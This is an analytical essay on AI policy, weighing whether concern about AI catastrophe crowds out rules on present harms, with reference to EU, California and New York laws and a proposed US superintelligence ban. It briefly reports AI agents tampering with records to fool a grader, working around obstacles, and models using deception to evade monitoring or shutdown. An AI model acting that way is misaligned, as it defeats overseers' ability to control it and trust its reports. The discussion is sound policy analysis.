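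## Does attention to catastrophe displace rules on present harm?

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how people assess such risks in public, quotes the editorial's complaint that "fearmongering narratives" are not constructive. The editorial's critics and supporters argued over whether worry about catastrophe leaves less attention for discrimination, deepfakes and other harm that AI already causes.

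The autocomplete claim makes this charge more serious, because if a text predictor could never cause a catastrophe, any time spent preventing one would be wasted. But the charge could be right even if the danger were real, since legislatures have limited time. It could also be true of legislators but not of the public, so it needs more than one kind of evidence.

### What frightening headlines do to other worries

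Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States.

Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

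The table gives the average effect of the headlines about existential risk. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
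| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
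| Seriousness of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about extinction made people take extinction more seriously but did not consistently make them worry less about anything else. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study supports the charge, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with more people in a third study and found no fall. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as the earlier one unlikely.

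These experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, so they can't rule out a slow effect from years of coverage. Participants also rated each risk separately and could give all of them a 9, whereas a Senate committee with time for one hearing has to choose among them. A survey of the public also can't show what lobbyists said in private, which bills a committee chair dropped or how a government divided its research budget. Looking at the rules themselves can help show whether attention to catastrophe has crowded out rules on present harm.

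### What sets off each law

The best-known recent laws in Europe, California and New York cover both kinds of danger.

| Law | What triggers its duties | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Capability: a model can competently perform a wide range of tasks | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data | Since August 2025 for new models |
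| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Capability, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Testing, risk reduction, security and reports of serious incidents | Since August 2025 for new models; the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; the heaviest duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Since January 2026 |
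| New York's RAISE Act | Computation and, after amendment, revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| California's SB 243 | Use: a chatbot that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations | Disclosure that it is a machine, a procedure for users who mention suicide and extra protection for children | Since January 2026 |
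| New York's AI companion law | Use: software that simulates a lasting human relationship | A procedure for users who mention suicide and regular reminders that it is not human | Since November 2025 |

None of these triggers depends on whether a model understands what it produces. The EU Act's definition of an AI system lists "predictions" among the outputs that bring a system within the law, so a company that called its product a mere text predictor would be describing something the Act covers.

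The reference to a system's "explicit or implicit objectives" in the EU Act and SB 53 definitions need not imply that the system has a mind. An objective can be one that a developer set, such as a high score in training. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its number of users or its performance on tests, both of which it can measure without examining the model's internal workings.

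The closest thing to a psychological test is in SB 53's list of incidents that developers must report. The list includes a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Someone who calls AI autocomplete could argue that a text predictor can't deceive anyone because it has no beliefs to misrepresent. A regulator could answer that "techniques" refers to conduct, such as faking a log. California's courts have not had to choose between these readings.

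New York's legislature originally aimed the RAISE Act at developers that spent more than $100 million on computation, and would have barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she and the legislature had agreed on substantial changes that brought it close to SB 53. One change based the trigger on revenue instead of spending, which is unrelated to how a model works internally. The dispute was about cost and whether different states' rules should match.

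California's own law, SB 53, also came out of a compromise. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he set up a working group whose report informed SB 53, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Members of Congress had opposed SB 1047 partly because it dealt with "extreme misuse scenarios". But the legislature had not neglected present harm in order to think about disasters, since California already had laws, as *Risk Assessment* notes, against deceptive AI in elections, deepfakes made without consent and discrimination at work.

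The following year provides better evidence. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and SB 243, the chatbot law, two weeks later. The same legislators had passed both bills in one session. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention to catastrophe displaces rules on present harm, though it doesn't prove that legislators would have passed no more of those rules if they had ignored catastrophe.

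In Europe, the rules on present harm have moved more slowly than those on general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months, while the duties on general-purpose models were already in force. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and businesses had lobbied for a delay because of the cost. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that attention to catastrophe displaced the rules on present harm.

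### "Gambling with our lives"

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for the problem. Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%.

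Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, quickly took up Coxon's warning. The warning did not prompt his bill, which he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had announced five days earlier, on 3 September, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office. They unveiled the text on 23 September.

Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a superintelligent system as one that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could be easily modified to do so. The definition also covers any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban both kinds of system and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. People who broke the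 ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving them.

The bill's triggers are capabilities, and it would also ban systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify its own functions. Testing for most of them doesn't require a theory of understanding. "Deceive" is less clear, for the same reason as in SB 53, and here a defendant could go to prison depending on what the word means. Legislators could avoid the problem by banning specific conduct, such as evading a shutdown command.

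Del Schlangen made a more basic objection in Reason, a libertarian magazine, on 19 November. The bill would ban any system with even one of six precursor characteristics, the first of which is a capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors had said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. On the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw systems already in use. It would prohibit developing, funding or possessing them, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as deliberate violations.

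Schlangen's reading of the text is persuasive, and the first definition strengthens it. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as matching human ability across a broad range of tasks, while news reports described it as exceeding human ability. Leading models arguably meet the summary's definition already. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and expressed enthusiasm for medical breakthroughs, so the sponsors may not have intended so wide a ban. They could fix much of this problem by exempting existing systems or setting measurable limits.

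Schlangen also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is less convincing as a general principle, since governments license explosives because of the harm they could do. It is stronger when someone can go to prison over a vaguely defined capability. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and hoped it might attract Republicans. Schlangen notes that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

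*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill "faces long odds" in a Republican Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI safety, asked for "a more measured approach", though it praised the sponsors. Sanders was also thinking of elections. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026).

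### The quarrel over "criti-hype"

Many of the sharpest attacks on the bill's premise came from the left. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, warning that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful it is.

The British writer Richard Seymour applied the term to Coxon and Hubinger in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Seymour accepts that both men are sincere, but argues that their fear justifies huge investment, because people who think the technology is dangerous conclude they should build it before somebody worse does.

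The essay in the socialist magazine also makes a careful version of the autocomplete claim. It argues that a language model is a fixed function that runs when someone uses it and has no more goals than a thermostat. Researchers may say that the model "wants" something because this helps them predict its output, but the "want" doesn't cause anything. In the essay's view, warnings of takeover depend on treating that convenient description as a real cause, which could then give rise to further goals such as self-preservation.

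This is a good reason to be careful with the word "goal", but it doesn't establish that the systems are safe, since OpenAI's agents kept working around obstacles in July whether or not they had goals in Seymour's sense. They also left notes for one another, which weakens the argument that a model doesn't persist over time. We don't know whether any of them would acquire the further goals Seymour describes, and calling them functions doesn't settle the question.

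Disconnect's *Bernie Sanders Has AI Policy All Wrong* uses the claim directly against Sanders. It says that no thought occurs behind a chatbot's prompt box, and that the software is "just looking for the parts of its dataset that best match the query". That describes a search engine, but a language model does not look through its training data when it answers. Without this claim, the article could still argue that layoffs deserve more of Sanders's attention than extinction.

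LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* argues that even politicians who distrust the technology industry have accepted its story of imminent transformation, and predicts a crisis caused by people overestimating AI. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic says that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. This differs from the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harm. Inflated claims could persuade a hospital to buy a bad product even if nobody's attention shifted, and the Zurich experiments did not test for that.

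In the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, wrote that Coxon's statement had set off "mass panic", which they considered the worst setting for making policy. They suspected that the industry was suddenly interested in slowing down because OpenAI and Anthropic were spending their investors' money very quickly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just proposed that the largest companies be allowed to coordinate a slowdown, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly setting up a body to regulate themselves. Wimbish and Dayen saw the beginnings of a cartel in these two developments.

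They wanted the government to use the laws it already has. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, made the same case that week, calling for AI companies to face liability for "dangerous, unvetted products", according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). One advantage of existing law is that enforcing it does not require a vote in Congress. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October without waiting for Congress to act.

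Existing law is weaker before anything has gone wrong. It generally gives no official the power to see a developer's test results before release, and it requires a victim to know who caused the damage. The cartel objection is strong against Amodei's proposal, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. It is weaker against a pause that Congress imposes on all of them and backs with prison sentences.

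In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, published in *Jacobin* the day after Seymour's essay appeared, Leigh Phillips (2026) answered the charge of criti-hype. Phillips conceded that suspicion was reasonable after years of hype about cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that earlier predictions of doom had failed. But Phillips argued that there were real wolves in the story of the boy who cried wolf, so people should examine the evidence each time rather than rely on a theory about why someone is raising the alarm.

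Phillips's evidence is that many of the people giving warnings have nothing to sell. They include independent academics, whistleblowers and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of risks to the banking system. A safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind supported the Sanders–Casar bill, which includes prison terms for people in their industry, and a marketing campaign would be unlikely to endorse such penalties.

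A warning from an independent source isn't advertising, but it may still be wrong. Bailey's concern about banks also gives little support to Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, which was one researcher's judgement. Phillips partly allows for this by arguing that AI could be far more dangerous than the sceptics admit even if extinction is implausible.

The dispute began well before September. In February, Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argued that people who dislike AI give up their influence over it if they also ignore it. It quoted the writer Tyler Austin Harper's statement that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all" and described Sanders as standing apart from others in his party. His bill left him less isolated, but after the autumn's arguments the left still had not agreed on which danger to put first.

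### What the two agendas take from each other

Phillips's list of independent voices includes an awkward example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with a limited budget that shifted its evaluations from ethical concerns to cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. When the government dropped the word "Safety" from the institute's name in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This shift is the clearest case of displacement in this debate, although ministers could have paid for both kinds of work.

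The evidence from the US Congress is much weaker. A bill to help copyright owners find out whether developers had trained on their work and another against fraudulent online advertising had been introduced but had not advanced by August, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Both had stalled before Coxon resigned. One of the few AI measures Congress has passed, the Take It Down Act of 2025, addresses a present harm by requiring websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes.

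Congress also lacks staff who could help it handle both subjects. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on new technology, after Newt Gingrich became Speaker in 1995. Moran (2026) argued in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that Congress should rebuild that expertise. A committee with its own engineers would depend less on companies' and critics' accounts of a model.

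The two agendas compete most directly when Congress considers pre-empting, or overriding, state law, but the greatest threat to state rules on present harm came from people who wanted less regulation of any kind. The ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 offered no federal rules in return. Lawfare pointed out that it threatened twenty states' laws on deepfakes in election campaigns and a Colorado law on the use of AI in important decisions. It would also have blocked laws like SB 53. The Fulcrum reported that Senator Ted Cruz later said the idea was "not at all dead". Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* described Cruz and President Trump as still pursuing it without a federal law to replace the state laws.

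Congress could strike a bargain that gives federal officials new powers over the most capable models and, in exchange, cancels state laws that companies dislike. A federal bill known as GAAIA would do roughly this. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for such models but said it should not pass in its current form. The institute preferred stronger federal powers and narrower pre-emption of state laws.

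Under a broad version of that trade, people who fear catastrophe would gain a regulator, and a job applicant in Colorado could lose protection against a discriminatory algorithm. Rules on present harm would then be displaced even if nobody had been distracted from those harms. Some of these rules are safer than others. When Trump ordered his administration in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws and draft a federal replacement, he told officials not to propose overriding state rules on child safety. That exception would probably protect much of a chatbot law for teenagers, but not a law about hiring.

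### One form, two kinds of incident

The two groups often ask for the same measures. The chapter of the EU Act that contains its rules on systemic risk also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, a form of disclosure that Emily Bender has long wanted. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. Independent audits could check a model both for racial bias and for whether it provides help with pathogens, although the two checks would need different specialists.

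A shared instrument may not cover both kinds of harm. If a teenager died after months of conversation with a chatbot, California's SB 243 might allow a lawsuit, but the death would probably not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, which covers loss of control, stolen models and disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion. The break-in at Hugging Face would be hard to fit into either law. It had nothing to do with companionship and injured nobody, and the agents that tampered with records did so to fool a grader rather than their developer.

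A legislature could close this gap with one reporting system that accepted both kinds of event and sent them to different offices. Developers already have to keep the records, and the state would learn about a pattern of smaller failures before one became a disaster. A single liability rule could also cover both, by making companies liable for harm from careless testing whether it affected one user or a whole city.

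Sanders supports a pause in building data centres, as does Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent campaigner against superintelligence. Residents may want the same pause because of their water supply or electricity bills. They can vote for it without agreeing with either man about what a language model understands, or even about whether it is dangerous.
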